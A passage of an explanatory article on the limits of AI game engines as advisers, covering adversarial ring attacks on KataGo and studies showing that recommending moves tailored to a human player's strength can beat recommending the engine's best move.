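| Training on example positions (May 2024 network) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | An elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
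| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the attack with the elongated ring won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But none of the defences solved the problem, and a human expert could reproduce several of the new attacks. To a person, the different rings are nearly the same and equally hard to defend against. The defended networks had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Because the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only meets an opponent with the same blind spots.

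This matters little for everyday study, because such positions are rare unless someone aims for them. A sensible rule would be to follow KataGo by default but check the position independently when a large ring of stones is running out of adjacent empty points. This rule doesn't cover the attack in which KataGo gives away two stones, because that attack doesn't involve a ring.

### When the best move is bad advice

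A correct move can be bad advice, because an engine's evaluation depends on the player finding all the right moves afterwards, and most players won't. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the lines engines recommend are often too difficult for most players, especially non-experts.

An experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries suggests that showing players the best move can hurt their play on later moves. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had people play full games with two kinds of help at critical moments. Sometimes the program showed the best move, and sometimes it only warned that the decision was important. Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but they made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the ones that followed. A warning improved the immediate move less, but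 it also improved the following moves. For expert players, warnings provided more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Both kinds of help led to better results than none.

Poulidis and colleagues think that telling players the best move interrupts their thinking and reduces their effort. Another possible reason is that the best move leads to positions players don't understand, whereas after a warning they reach positions they chose themselves. If so, showing them a move that leads to positions they understand might work better.

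Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, recommend the move that will lead to the best result if the player carries on playing as usual. Let π_H(a | s) be the probability that a player of a given strength makes move a in position s. Let Q_H(s, a) be the player's expected score after that move if people of that strength play the rest of the game. Without advice, the player's expected score is

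V_H(s) = Σ_a π_H(a | s) · Q_H(s, a)

The recommended move and the gain from it are

a_H = argmax_a Q_H(s, a)

gain = Q_H(s, a_H) − V_H(s)

Stockfish also looks for the move with the highest value, but it assumes the best possible play from then on.

In this invented position, move A is a sacrifice that wins if the player then finds three difficult moves in a row, and loses otherwise. Move B exchanges queens and leads to a simple endgame. Move C is an ordinary developing move.

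| Move | Score with perfect play | Expected score, weaker player | Expected score, stronger player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The weaker player finds each of the three difficult moves in A 60% of the time, so A succeeds with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22. The stronger player finds each one 95% of the time, so the probability is about 0.86. The weaker player scores more than 0.50 with B because opponents at that level also make mistakes.

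Without advice, the weaker player chooses A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%, for an expected score of 0.49. Recommending B raises this score by 0.16. Recommending A, the only move that wins by force, lowers it by 0.27, although A is the best advice for the stronger player.

### Models of human play

The method depends on predicting what people will do. A standard engine is no use for this, because even when weakened it may not make the mistakes people make. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes the Maia project, which trains networks to predict the moves of people at various skill levels. Later models also learn the habits of individual players. *Maia-2* (2024) covers the whole range of skill with a single model, but groups the strongest players together because their moves are deep and hard to model.

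Narayanan and colleagues built a model of the same general type by further training an existing Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess blitz games by players rated 400 to 2800. The model takes the player's rating as an input and predicts both the next move and the result of the game, so it can estimate π_H and V_H for any rating.

They first tested the method on simulated players. They took 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings, made one recommended move, and let the model play both sides to the end. Their recommendations led to better results than Stockfish's at every rating, by just over 2 percentage points at 800 and about 0.3 points at 2400. This test favours their method, though, because the same model chose the moves and played the rest of the game.

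Whether their method does better than Stockfish depends on how often it gives advice. In simulated full games, it beat Stockfish for players rated 800 when it chose up to half of the player's moves, but for players rated 2400 only when it chose up to 5%. Stockfish did better beyond those limits. As the program chooses more of the moves, the rest of the game looks less like human play, so it becomes more reasonable to assume that strong moves will follow.

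### Twenty players and 600 games

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 people from local chess clubs. Seven were rated 800–1600, six 1600–2000 and seven 2000–2400. Each played 30 games from positions suited to their rating. In ten games the first move was the kind a human would choose, in ten it was Stockfish's, and in ten it was the one with the best predicted result for a human. Participants took over after this move and played on against the model at blitz speed.

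Players rated below 2000 scored significantly better after the value-aware move than after either of the others (p < 0.001). At the lowest ratings, the difference was more than 35 percentage points. The strongest players scored the same after the value-aware move as after Stockfish's.

These large gains come from unusual positions, because the researchers chose only those in which the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's move and ordinary human play. They explain that they might have needed tens of thousands of games with random positions, where the expected advantage is a couple of points at most. The study therefore shows that the best move can be bad advice for a club player, but it does not show that this is usually the case.

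This selection may also help explain the result for strong players. Choosing the most extreme predictions tends to favor positions where the model is wrong, so the real advantage should be smaller than predicted on average. With only about 70 games per condition in the top group, a ten-point difference could also have gone unnoticed.

The study also did not measure whether players would rely on the program's advice. The program had already made the move, so players could not reject it, and they received no explanation. In practice, a player might check the recommendation with Stockfish, see that it gives up a forced win, and stop trusting the adviser. An honest explanation would have to include both the fact that another move is stronger and the reason this one is easier to play.

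### Fitting the explanation to the player

A program that always recommends the easier move might also keep players from learning the harder one. Narayanan and colleagues leave the effects on learning to future work, but their formula suggests how an explanation could help. Suppose that, in the invented position, explaining the sacrifice raised the weaker player's chance of finding each difficult move from 60% to 90%. The sacrifice would then succeed with probability 0.9³, or 0.73, making it better advice than the queen exchange at 0.65. If the explanation raised the chance only to 80%, the sacrifice would succeed with probability 0.51, and the player should still exchange queens.

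Whether a move is good advice can depend on its explanation. A player who understands why a sacrifice works but can't find the next three moves is better off not playing it. The explanation has to cover the moves that the player would miss, and a model of human play could help identify them. In a preliminary analysis, Narayanan and colleagues found that their program's recommendations to weaker players, but not to stronger ones, were strongly associated with a weak enemy king. They suggest that weaker players need help to finish an attack. A novice may need to see the checkmate, even if a note that the king is exposed might be enough for an expert.
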